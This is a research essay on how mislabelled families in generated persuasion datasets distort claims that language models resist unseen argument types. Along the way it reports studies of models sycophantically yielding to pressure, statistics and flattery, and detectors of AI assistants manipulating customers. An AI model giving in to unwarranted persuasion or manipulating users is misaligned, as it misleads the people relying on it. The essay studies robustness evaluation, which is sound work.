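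Contrasting examples show the generator what to avoid. A prompt for social proof could include a text that relies on other people's agreement and a similar one that mentions a poll but argues from consequences. The generator may copy the subject and phrasing of the good example, which would make the texts within a family more alike. Using examples on several topics and changing them between requests should reduce this. A general instruction to avoid the obvious answer is riskier, because the prompts that pushed Schaeffer and colleagues' models away from clichés also roughly doubled the share of answers that the labelling model couldn't classify.

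A good way to keep content constant is to write one argument with a fixed set of reasons and have the generator rewrite it with each technique. However, in *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) found in a manual check that rewriting a claim with a persuasion technique can change what it asserts. In a moral argument, the generator could rewrite "the bill might spare some patients pain" as "everyone knows that the bill will end suffering", which adds an appeal to popular opinion but also makes the claim stronger.

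Readers should therefore compare each rewrite with its original. The guidelines in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (2026) are a good model, because they have two annotators judge separately whether a text preserves the facts, whether it is persuasive and whether it follows the persuasion instruction. Readers should also look for rewrites that keep the whole original argument and only add a sentence of flattery, since these have the right content but hardly use the technique.

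Rejecting texts that lack the labelled technique can make the reasons in the remaining texts more alike. Kim and colleagues tested six automatic evaluators on pairs of model-written essays, one with a common main argument and one with a unique one. Every evaluator favoured the common argument, in 62% to 72% of debates. These evaluators were scoring quality or general appeal, so a judge asked only about the technique may not share the bias. The researcher can check by comparing the variety of reasons before and after rejection.

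Rejecting texts for using unrequested techniques can also go too far. If she discards every flattery text that also gives a reason, the remaining ones give the tested model no grounds for changing its view, whereas many of the logical appeals do. A difference between the two families could then come from the strength of the arguments rather than the technique. To avoid this, she can give every family the same mix of strong and weak reasons, and reject a text only if the requested technique is missing or makes up too little of the argument.

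## How does mislabelling distort claims of robustness to unseen families?

A researcher can train a model on only some families of argument, but people will try others on it. In the held-out design, she trains the model on several families, then tests it on new arguments from those families and on arguments from a family left out of training. If the two scores are close, she concludes that the model learned something general about weighing arguments, not just how to handle particular patterns.

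A claim of robustness to unseen families depends on the family labels in both the training and test sets, since some test arguments may belong to families used in training and some training arguments may belong to the held-out family.

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt and colleagues used an algorithm to find suspicious labels in ten datasets and had people check them. They estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average, but correcting the errors didn't change how models ranked. This is less reassuring for the held-out design because, in an ordinary test set, the label serves as the right answer and every model is scored against the same wrong labels. In the held-out design, the family label determines which of a model's two scores an argument counts towards, so errors can change the gap between the scores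 even if the researcher judges every response correctly.

### Mislabelled arguments in the test set

A model's resistance to a family is the share of unwarranted arguments from that family after which it keeps its view. Its observed resistance on a test is the average of its resistance to each realised family, weighted by that family's share of the test. If family k makes up a share w_k of the test and the model's resistance to it is r_k, then

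R_obs = Σ w_k · r_k

When a share w of the held-out test belongs to trained families and the rest to the new family, this becomes

R_obs = (1 − w)·r_new + w·r_trained

Here is a hypothetical example. A model's resistance is 0.90 for trained families and 0.60 for the new one, a gap of 0.30. Suppose that 25.2% of the held-out test really belongs to trained families. This is the share of English NLAS-multi arguments that failed the linguists' first check, for whatever reason. Observed resistance is then

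0.748 × 0.60 + 0.252 × 0.90 ≈ 0.676

The gap shrinks from 0.30 to 0.224, so the model seems to generalise better than it does. Arguments in the comparison set can also be mislabelled. If a share u of the arguments labelled with trained families belongs to the new family, the observed gap is (1 − w − u) times the true one. With w and u both at 25.2%, the observed gap is 0.149, about half the true one.

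If only the held-out test has errors, the researcher can rearrange the formula to recover the true value:

r_new = (R_obs − w·r_trained) / (1 − w) = (0.676 − 0.227) / 0.748 ≈ 0.60

This assumes that she knows w, that the comparison set is correctly labelled (otherwise r_trained will be wrong too), that the model resists the mislabelled arguments as often as it resists ordinary arguments from trained families, and that the correctly labelled arguments are a fair sample of the new family. The last two assumptions are the most doubtful.

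### Errors can make a model look better or worse

Mislabelled arguments may be unusually hard to resist. If the model's resistance to them is 0.40, observed resistance in the example is 0.748 × 0.60 + 0.252 × 0.40, or about 0.550, and the gap looks larger than it is. The last column of the table shows the result if the researcher still applies the correction above, which assumes a resistance of 0.90.

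| Resistance to the mislabelled arguments | Observed resistance | Observed gap | "Corrected" resistance (true value 0.60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.676 | 0.224 | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0.550 | 0.350 | 0.43 |

In the bottom two rows, the correction does more harm than good.

Mislabelling can distort robustness results because persuasion techniques can differ considerably in their effects. *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (2026) tested 65 tactics on 12 vision-language models, which take images as well as text. On average, the models gave in to statistics 86.5% of the time, to extreme pressure 40.0% of the time, and to the least effective tactic 25.5% of the time. If a researcher held out extreme pressure for testing, but 25.2% of her texts used statistics instead, the models would give in 51.7% of the time at these rates, and would look less robust to pressure than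 they are. If she held out statistics and the same share used pressure instead, the rate would fall from 86.5% to 74.8%, and the models would look more robust to statistics than they are. These are averages over models that differed a good deal from one another, and Shen and colleagues likewise found with LoFa that different models are weak against different fallacies. The same set of wrong labels could therefore make one model look more robust than it is and another look less robust.

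Mislabelling matters much less when tactics work about equally well. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested models in simulated emergency-care consultations. The models gave in to five tactics at rates between 35.1% and 39.3%, and no two tactics differed significantly. Mislabelling a quarter of the texts for one tactic would change its rate by about one percentage point at most. But similar rates don't show that the labels are right, because the rates would also converge if generic drift had made the five tactics alike.

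Different appeals can push a model's moral judgments in opposite directions. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen (2026) collected 129,156 judgments of everyday dilemmas from four models. Social proof made the models blame the narrator more, while the narrator's attempts to justify themselves often backfired. If a batch mixes an appeal that increases blame with one that reduces it, the effects can partly cancel, and the model may seem steady even though each appeal changes its judgments.

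### Why a simple correction can fail

The mixture formula always holds arithmetically, but the simple correction fails when label errors are related to how hard the arguments are. Suppose half the topics in a test are easy and half are hard. The model resists the new family 80% of the time on easy topics and 40% of the time on hard ones, so its true average is 60%. The generator misses the requested scheme in 10% of requests on easy topics and 40% on hard ones.

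Even if the researcher finds and removes every mislabelled text, 60% of the remaining texts are on easy topics, so measured resistance is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.64. This is higher than the correct 0.60 because the generator failed most often on the hard topics, where the model was weakest. She can recover 0.60 by giving easy and hard topics equal weight, but only if she knows which topics are hard and failures within each group are random.

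Persuasive force can cause a similar problem, because readers who must choose one label for a compound argument may pick the scheme of its most convincing part. A text that cites a physician weakly but argues strongly from consequences would then leave the expert-opinion family, while one with the opposite balance would stay. The remaining test would contain unusually strong appeals to expertise, and the model would look less robust to the family than it is.

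If the researcher knows only that w is 0.252 and observed resistance is 0.676, resistance to the mislabelled arguments could be anything from 0 to 1, so resistance to the correctly labelled ones could be anywhere from 0.57 to 0.90. This range includes both a larger gap than in the example and no gap. She can narrow it by calculating the model's resistance separately for arguments whose labels readers have confirmed and those they have relabelled, although the precision depends on how many she checks.

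### Held-out arguments in the training data

Suppose the training set has 1,900 arguments, and 3% of them use the held-out scheme, expert opinion, but are labelled as other schemes. The model has then been trained on 57 appeals to experts, so the family isn't unseen, even though the training labels may be 97% accurate. Compound arguments could add many more examples, because a text with the correct main label can also cite an expert.

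Correcting the test labels can't undo this, because the 57 training arguments have already affected the model's parameters. Suppose the model's resistance to expert opinion would have been 0.60 without those arguments and is 0.75 with them. A perfectly labelled test will correctly give 0.75. But the researcher's claim is about a model that was never trained on expert opinion, and to get one she would have to remove the 57 arguments and train again.

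The clearest evidence comes from image recognition. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) examines why CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, does so well on drawings and paintings. Researchers had often treated these "renditions" as a new domain for CLIP, although its training images, which came from the web, included many of them.

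The researchers labelled 19,000 training images and 12,000 test images by hand, and used some of the training images to build classifiers that separate photographs from renditions. They set the classifiers to be correct on 98% of the images they accepted, which left out many uncertain ones. They then trained CLIP on several collections of 57 million images. The table gives its average accuracy on renditions before and after they removed images of the wrong kind from the tests.

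| Training images | Original tests | Cleaned tests |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 22.0% | 17.8% |
| Random web images, an estimated 8–14% of them renditions | 40.7% | 39.6% |
| 13 million renditions, the rest natural images | 40.5% | 40.8% |

Cleaning the tests barely changed the score of the model trained on random web images. If the researchers had stopped there, they could have reported an accuracy of 39.6% on a supposedly unseen domain. Training without renditions reduced that accuracy to 17.8%.

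Removing near-copies of the test images isn't enough either. An earlier study had done this, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 6.4% of its remaining training images were renditions. Similarly, a researcher who deletes every training argument that closely resembles a test argument may leave dozens of other appeals to experts. These CLIP models learned from scratch, but a language model has read many appeals to experts before its robustness training begins, so for it "unseen" can only mean absent from that training. The size of the effect may therefore be very different for arguments.

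Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, trained language models on semantic duplicates, which restate test items in different words. About four duplicates per 10,000 training items raised scores on a reasoning benchmark by 10 to 11 percentage points, even on test questions whose own duplicates were not in the training data. In other experiments, such gains mostly didn't extend to related benchmarks. A small amount of leakage can therefore look like general improvement when models are tested on only one benchmark.

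A share of 3% is 75 times as large as four in 10,000, but the two aren't directly comparable, because two appeals to experts on different topics have much less in common than two versions of the same puzzle. Spiesberger and colleagues also found no comparable gain from training on similar items that weren't duplicates. So whether 57 mislabelled arguments matter is an open question for each study.

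Searching for shared words is unlikely to find the leaked arguments. None of the standard methods that Spiesberger and colleagues tried removed more than 6.5% of the semantic duplicates, and arguments that share only a scheme may have even fewer words in common. A person or a tested judge has to read the training arguments. To measure the effect of leakage, the researcher can train one model without the 57 leaked arguments and another without 57 chosen at random from the correctly labelled ones. Both training sets are then the same size, so the difference between the models' performance on the held-out family, preferably measured over several training runs, estimates how much the leaked arguments contributed.

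### Wrong labels or related schemes?

A model can also do well on a held-out scheme because it trained on a closely related one. Suppose expert opinion is held out and position to know is in the training set. If a training text that cites a professor of palliative medicine is labelled "position to know", and the researcher's definitions put professors under expert opinion, the label is wrong and she can remove the text. But even if all the training texts are correctly labelled, such as those that cite nurses on their own wards, the model can still learn from them to recognise when a source is well placed to know, and this will help it with texts that cite professors.

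Correcting the labels doesn't remove the benefit of training on similar schemes, because that benefit isn't a labelling error. The model does generalise, but between similar schemes. This supports the claim that it can handle appeals to experts after training on other appeals to sources, but not the claim that it can handle any new kind of argument.

Some texts are hard to place on either side of this distinction. In a check on human-written arguments, Singh and colleagues found that their classifier had labelled a citation of the scientific consensus on climate change as an appeal to the majority. The label is wrong if the argument relies on the scientists' expertise, but a consensus also depends on how many people agree. Such a text doesn't belong in the strict test set if the trained scheme is an acceptable label for it, whichever explanation is right.

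### Holding out one scheme or a whole group

The researcher can avoid much of this ambiguity by holding out a group of related schemes, such as every scheme that relies on a source. The model then can't train on arguments from position to know before it is tested on arguments from expert opinion. Mislabelling within the group also does less damage, because an argument from position to know that is labelled as expert opinion is still held out. The error would make the scores for individual schemes wrong without affecting the split between training and test data.

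*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compares similar choices for testing classifiers that detect malicious prompts. One method tests the classifier on each dataset in turn after training it on the others, which can include the same kind of attack. The other holds out a whole category of attack. Holding out each family in turn is useful for arguments too, since a researcher who holds out only one may happen to choose an easy one.

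How well a detector generalises can depend heavily on what is held out from training. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) tested detectors of manipulation by AI assistants. Its measure was AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a manipulative reply above a harmless one, where 50% is equal to guessing. On an unseen subject domain, AUROC fell only from 88.6% to 88.4%. On an unseen kind of customer vulnerability, it fell from 84.0% to 73.0%. Less training data doesn't explain the second drop, because the comparison detector in that test was trained on the same number of replies. A detector that generalises to new subjects may therefore still perform worse on a new means of influence.

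Group hold-out needs this kind of control because it removes more training data. In *UniGADD* (2026), a study of deepfake detection, accuracy on images from unseen generators was 15.1 percentage points lower when 13 generators were missing from training than when three were. A rival method lost 30.9 points. With more generators missing, the test images may have been less like the training images, but the detectors also had far fewer examples to learn from. Researchers can separate these causes by comparing results from the group hold-out with results from a training set of the same size that includes some of the group.

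A study of biased reasoning shows the difference between near and distant families. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 to reason the same way whether or not the user suggested an answer. They then tested it on eight other biases, where the average rate of biased reasoning fell by 37%, compared with 12% for a control model trained on its own unbiased answers.

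But three of the eight biases resemble the trained one. In two of them, the prompt also presents a particular answer as correct, and in the third the user asks "Are you sure?" Averaging the published rates separately for these three and the other five gives:

| Held-out biases | Before training | Control model | After consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three similar to the trained bias | 39.7% | 33.0% | 17.3% |
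| Five others | 43.6% | 39.8% | 32.0% |

The rate fell by 56% for the similar biases and 27% for the others. The biases could be grouped differently, and Chua and colleagues see no obvious pattern in which ones improved. Two of the less similar biases improved by nearly 60%. Still, an average over eight "held-out" biases partly depends on how many of them are similar to the trained one. The result most relevant to argument studies, for prompts that contained reasoning for a wrong answer, was among the weakest, with the rate falling only from 67% to 59%.

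### Accepting good arguments

A model can score perfectly on resistance by ignoring every argument, so to assess robustness the researcher also needs to measure how often the model changes its view after a warranted argument. The mixture formula applies to this measure too, but with different rates, so the same wrong labels can affect the two scores differently.

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) reports that when a user repeated the correct answer, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini changed their position in 78.1% of cases on average, and when the user repeated a wrong answer, they did so in 32.2%. With logical appeals, the figures were 85.4% and 40.3%. If repetition were the held-out technique and 25.2% of its texts were actually logical appeals, the figures for "repetition" would be 79.9% and 34.2%, making the models look slightly better at accepting corrections and slightly worse at resisting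 errors.

Drift can also change whether the model *should* update. If a generator is asked for a bad appeal to authority but writes a good argument from consequences, a model that changes its view is right to do so, but the researcher will count this as a failure. If good arguments labelled as bad were as common as "fallacy-like but valid" comments are in CoCoLoFa (about 5%), a perfectly robust model would lose about five points.

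Leaked examples in the training data can teach the model the wrong lesson. If all 57 appeals to experts in the earlier example were bad, the model might learn to reject all such appeals. It would become more resistant to the held-out family but less willing to accept sound expert arguments. Singh and colleagues' fallacy classifier made the same mistake. It often flagged sound arguments that shared a scheme with a fallacy, including 78.8% of the sound appeals to authority based on Argotario's examples.

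Other training experiments show why one score isn't enough. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024), models trained only to resist became worse at accepting good persuasion, and models trained only to accept became worse at resisting bad persuasion. Only training on both skills consistently improved both. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports a related problem in moral reasoning. After a model was trained on moral arguments it had judged itself, its verdicts flipped half as often when only the presentation changed, but its accuracy fell and it followed the prompt's framing more often. Measuring only the flips would have made the training look successful.

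### What published studies have held out

There appears to be no published study that trains a model for robustness on some argumentation schemes or persuasion techniques, tests it on others, and reports a check of the labels in both sets. The closest studies either hold out something other than schemes or techniques, or don't hold out a family at all.

Chua and colleagues' study has the right structure, and most of its labels are fairly safe because the researchers inserted the biases directly into the prompts, where it is easy to check whether, for example, a black square appears next to an answer. But the study treats "argument" as a single category, and the inserted reasoning could use any scheme, so the study can't show whether training on one scheme helps with another.

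*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tests several forms of influence. It trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on cases in which a user suggested a wrong answer. The probe still worked on paraphrases, new questions and a new dataset, but at its original threshold it did no better than chance when the form of influence was qualitatively different. Removing selected parts of the model was more encouraging, as it reduced how often the model went along with users who argued for their suggested answer from 72.1% to 45.5%. This paper, too, treats all arguments as one form of influence.

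The fine-tuning experiment in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* used different types of appeal but held none out for testing. The researchers trained each of six models on 400 cases in which persuasion had worked, drawn from all their strategies, and tested it on 100 more from the same mixture. GPT-4o-mini's resistance rose from 60.1% to 98.6%, while Llama 3.3 70B's barely moved, from 13.1% to 13.7%. GPT-4o-mini's gain is impressive, but it was measured on strategies included in the training data. An annotator also rated a sample of 900 messages for quality and gave them an average of 4.38 out of 5. The problems found included off-topic emotional appeals, but a quality score doesn't measure how many messages used the technique on their label.

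Fallacy researchers often hold out datasets instead. *Are LLMs Good Zero-Shot Fallacy Classifiers?* (2024) found that prompted language models did better than trained classifiers on datasets the classifiers weren't trained on. But a new dataset can contain the same fallacies in a different style, so a classifier that does well on it may still fail on a fallacy missing from its training data.

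## How many arguments must be checked by hand, and what should be reported?

Suppose a researcher reads a random sample of n generated arguments and finds that a share p of them match their intended labels. The usual 95% interval for the match rate of the whole batch is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With a match rate of 90%, the margin depends on the sample size as follows:

| Arguments checked | Margin |
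|---|---|
| 30 | ±11 percentage points |
| 100 | ±6 |
| 400 | ±3 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many arguments. The formula is also inaccurate for small samples with few failures. For 27 matches out of 30, it gives an upper limit above 100%. Wilson's interval is more accurate near 0% and 100%, and for the same sample it runs from 74% to 97%.

A hand check that finds no failures may still have missed some. In the earlier example, 57 of 1,900 training arguments appealed to experts without being labelled as doing so. A researcher who read 100 arguments at random would have almost a 5% chance of finding none of the 57. If there were only ten such arguments, she would have to read about 490 to be equally sure of finding at least one.

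These margins cover only the error from checking a random sample instead of every argument. If readers tend to accept arguments that don't match their labels, a larger sample will narrow the margins but won't remove the bias from the estimated rate.

### One rate for each family

Suppose 19 of 20 families have a match rate of 93% and the other has a rate of 33%. The overall rate is 90%, which looks fine. A random sample of 100 arguments contains about five from the failing family, and about one sample in eight contains two or fewer of them, so the researcher could easily miss the problem.

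She should therefore stratify the check by drawing a separate random sample from each family. With 100 arguments from each of 20 families, there are 2,000 arguments to read, or 4,000 labels if two people read each one. At two minutes per label, that is about 133 hours of work. MAFALDA took 39 minutes per text. At that rate, 2,000 texts would need 1,300 person-hours, although MAFALDA's time included finding and discussing the fallacious passages.

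She could check fewer arguments by starting with 30 per family, or 600 in total, and looking more closely at any family with six or more failures. This rule flags about 92% of families whose true match rate is 70%. It also flags about 7% of families whose true rate is 90%, or one or two in 20. She should estimate the rate for flagged families from a fresh sample, because families picked for having many failures tend to look worse in the first sample than they are. The held-out families and the trained families closest to them need 100 checks each regardless of the first 30 results, since the robustness claim depends on them.

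### Correcting a judge with a human sample

A language-model judge can label every argument, and a smaller human sample can then correct its pass rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of matching arguments that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of mismatched arguments that it rejects. The correction is the same as the earlier one for lenient readers, where s is sensitivity and 1 − f is specificity.

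Suppose a judge accepts 92% of a batch and has a sensitivity of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.60. The formula then corrects the match rate to 0.52 / 0.59, or about 0.88. Out of 1,000 arguments, about 881 match their labels and 119 don't. The judge accepts 872 of the matching arguments and 48 of the others, so about 5% of the 920 accepted arguments are still mislabelled, and the formula can't identify which ones.

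A judge can agree with the correct labels on most arguments and still have low specificity, as may be true of LoFa's judge. The judge in this example agrees on 94% of the arguments but accepts two in five of the mismatched ones. To measure its specificity, the researcher has to test it on arguments she already knows are mismatched.

A random sample of 100 arguments contains only about 12 failures. With so few, a measured specificity of 0.60 has a margin of about ±0.28, and the corrected match rate could be from 0.77 to 0.92. With 100 known failures, uncertainty about specificity would leave the corrected rate between 0.86 and 0.90, but a checker would have to read more than 800 random arguments to find that many.

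Measuring the judge's specificity on failures taken from its own rejections doesn't work, because the result would always be 100%. Planted decoys are a reasonable substitute if they are as hard to spot as real failures. If the judge rejects 95% of easy decoys, the formula gives a match rate of 0.93 instead of 0.88.

No formula can correct the results of a judge that passes every argument. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge that reported no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. In the example above, a pass rate of 100% would give a "corrected" match rate of 102%. The same paper warns against applying error rates measured on one kind of unit to another. For instance, a specificity measured on single inferences can't correct a pass rate for whole texts.

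The correction also fails if the judge's accuracy varies between families and the researcher uses one pair of error rates for all of them. Take two families with these made-up figures, and suppose sensitivity is 0.99 for both:

| | True match rate | Judge's specificity | Pass rate | "Corrected" with a shared specificity of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hominem | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.901 | 0.85 |
| Analogy | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.932 | 0.90 |

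The analogies are ten points worse, but they look five points better in the corrected figures. The correction widens the false gap in the raw pass rates because it divides that gap by 0.59.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data, when judges graded two models' answers to biology questions. J, the formula's denominator, measures how well a judge separates right answers from wrong ones. For one judge, J was 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's, and a correction with shared error rates could favor the wrong model with high statistical confidence. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each group, and the difference between groups, with intervals. An interval for the difference that includes zero doesn't prove that sharing error rates is safe, because a small sample will often produce such an interval even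 when J differs between the groups.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) is a good example of how to report a correction for a model's errors. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to classify pairs of items from different reviewers of the same scientific paper as similar or dissimilar. On 164 pairs with known answers, it correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers state that the correction assumes constant error rates across all 65,704 pairs. Because pairs from the same paper may resemble each other, they calculated their intervals by resampling whole papers. A study of arguments could resample whole topics in the same way.

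### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference is a more general way to combine a few human labels with many automatic ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, apply it to averages, medians and regression coefficients, among other quantities. For a match rate, the estimate is

judge's pass rate on the large set − (judge's pass rate on the hand-labelled set − readers' match rate on that set)

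Suppose readers check a random 200 arguments and find that 176 match. The judge accepts 174 of those 176 and 10 of the other 24, so its pass rate on the 200 is 92%, four points above the readers' 88%. If it also passes 92% of another 2,000 arguments, the estimate for those is 92 − 4, or 88%. Three methods give the same estimate from these labels, with different margins:

| Method | Margin |
|---|---|
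| Hand check alone | ±4.5 percentage points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±5.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.6 |

A hand check alone would require reading about 320 arguments to get ±3.6 points. The Rogan–Gladen correction does worse than ignoring the judge, mainly because it estimates specificity from only 24 failures.

Lee and colleagues found the same problem when they tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. None of the judges was accurate enough for the Rogan–Gladen correction to beat a hand check with the same number of labels. Their formula implies that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 93% on both to beat the hand check when the match rate is 90%, but only about 85% when the match rate is 50%. A good generator therefore makes the judge less useful for estimating the match rate, though the judge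 can still pick out doubtful texts.

Prediction-powered inference doesn't require an accurate judge, but a poor one can make the confidence interval wider than it would be with the hand check alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by adjusting the judge's weight; a weight of zero leaves only the hand check.

The method assumes that the hand-labelled arguments come from the same distribution as the rest, so the researcher has to draw them at random and can't add decoys. It also assumes the judge is independent of the data. If she rewrites the prompt until the judge does well on those 200 arguments, its errors on them will understate its errors elsewhere.

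The Rogan–Gladen correction works even if the hand-labelled set has a different match rate from the full set of arguments, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. It is therefore the better choice for a researcher who already has a collection of known failures. If she can read a fresh random sample from each family, prediction-powered inference is safer because it lets the judge's accuracy vary between families. Both methods assume the readers' labels are correct, so for schemes on which trained readers often disagree, she should repeat the calculation with each reader's labels and see how much the estimate changes.

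### Many arguments from few families

A researcher may have thousands of correctly labelled arguments and still have too few families. In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark described the same problem in research on language. Experimenters showed many people a small set of words, then drew conclusions about words in general. Their statistics allowed for differences between people but treated the words as if no others existed. Clark called this the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Wolsiefer explains that such results generalise to new participants only if the stimuli are exactly the same.

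Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments with no real effect and found that tests that ignored one source of variation could, in extreme cases, give false positives at least ten times as often as intended. Mitterer (2022), in *A “names-as-fixed-effect fallacy” in studies of name-based racial discrimination*, raised the same objection to a study that emailed more than 250,000 people from senders with Black or White names but used only ten names.

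Persuasion researchers often used a single message to represent a whole kind of message. Jackson and Jacobs (1983), in *Generalizing about Messages*, argued that experiments should include several messages of each kind and treat differences between them as random variation. A critic proposed keeping single-message experiments and combining their results later. *The Search for Reliable Generalizations About Messages* (1988) replied that using many messages in each experiment is more dependable and efficient.

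Some researchers disputed that stimuli must always count as random. Raaijmakers (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, responded to what he saw as misconceptions about Clark's critique. Some in the later debate argued that carefully matching or counterbalancing the items greatly reduces the bias in a test that considers only participants. The equivalent here is to write every family's arguments about the same claims with the same reasons. This makes comparisons between the tested families fairer but provides no information about families outside the test.

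Later evidence supports Jackson and Jacobs's worry. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 message variations, such as whether a message tells a story. The average effects were small, with a typical correlation of about 0.10, and a new study could find an effect in either direction. The persuasiveness of one batch of flattery from one generator may therefore be a poor predictor of how persuasive other flattery is.

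Suppose a model resists 55%, 70% and 85% of unwarranted arguments from three held-out families, with 100 arguments per family. If the researcher pools all 300, she gets 70% with a margin of about ±5 points, which is right for new arguments from the same three families in the same proportions. If she wants to generalise to other families, she has only three observations, and the margin is about ±37 points. Thousands more arguments from the same families would reduce it only to about ±36. Dividing the same 300 arguments equally among ten families would reduce it to about ±12, if those families varied to the same extent.

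Even the ±37 is valid only if the three families are a random sample of all families. Researchers usually choose families that are easy to define and generate, and nobody has a complete list to sample from. She could draw at random from a published list, such as Walton's, and limit her claim to the schemes on it.

With three families, she can still report the model's resistance to each one, and a single clear failure refutes the claim that the model is robust to every unseen family. Three successes are much weaker evidence, because a model that fails on a third of all families would still resist three randomly chosen ones about 30% of the time. She would need 20 successes in a row to rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 14% of families.

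*The generalizability crisis* extends Clark's argument to tasks and research sites. With generated arguments, results can also vary with the generator, the prompt and the topics. A model that resists 20 families of arguments about euthanasia, all written by one generator, might do worse on another generator's arguments about theft.

### Which arguments remain after discarding failures

Removing mislabelled arguments raises the match rate of the remaining set, but it can also change what the family contains. Suppose a researcher requests 100 arguments from expert opinion, 50 for factual claims, such as that palliative care controls pain, and 50 for moral verdicts on euthanasia. The generator often adds an argument from consequences to reach a moral verdict, so readers accept 45 of the factual arguments but only 25 of the moral ones. Factual arguments now make up 64% of the family instead of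 50%, so even though every remaining label is correct, the test mostly covers cases in which experts have relevant authority.

As with easy and hard topics, she can restore the balance with weights, but only if the 25 surviving moral arguments resemble the 25 she discarded. They may differ, because readers and judges more easily accept arguments that use a scheme's stock phrases. The weights also give any odd text among the surviving moral arguments more influence on the result.

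Requesting replacements for the same topics restores the numbers but carries the risks of regeneration described earlier. The replacements are also likely to come from the requests within each topic that are easiest for the generator. If she has matched arguments across families, every discarded text leaves its partners without a match.

She should therefore keep the discarded texts, record why each one failed, and run the tested model on them too. If the model responds to them much as it does to the accepted texts, discarding them probably made little difference. Singh and colleagues count rejected arguments by reason, which is a useful start, but a robustness study should also break the counts down by family and topic.

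### What to report

The table shows what a report should contain, with made-up entries for a held-out family of arguments from expert opinion.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitions | Walton's template. Nurses describing their own wards count as position to know. |
| Labelling rule | Readers mark every scheme and list acceptable alternatives. An argument matches if the requested scheme leads to its final conclusion. |
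| Blind or not | Two readers labelled each text blind, then saw the intended label and said whether it also fitted. |
| Agreement | Raw agreement, kappa and the counts behind them, for each family. |
| Match rate | 117 of 150 (78%, ±7 points). |
| Confusion matrix | Of the other 33, readers labelled 21 consequences, 7 position to know and 5 "none of these". |
| Discarded texts | 12 of 150, of which 9 were about moral verdicts. One attempt per request. |
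| Judge, if used | Model, version and date, with the counts behind its sensitivity and specificity for each family. |
| Training set | How many training arguments readers checked, and how many used expert opinion. |
| Results | Resistance of 61% (±10 points) on 84 texts under strict labels, and 70% (±8) on 138 under lenient ones. |

In the last row, the strict set contains only texts that blind readers labelled as expert opinion and in which no trained scheme is an acceptable label. The lenient set contains every text for which expert opinion is acceptable, including compound arguments. The researcher should choose both rules before she sees the model's responses, or she may pick the one that gives the better result.

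If the model's resistance to trained families is 72%, the lenient result suggests that it generalises almost perfectly, while the strict one suggests a gap of 11 points. The claim that the model generalises then depends on the 54 texts found only in the lenient set, so she should publish them with their labels. Strict screening also favours short arguments with a single inference, which may explain part of the difference. She can check this by comparing the two sets on length and number of reasons, and by running the same comparison on arguments from the trained families.
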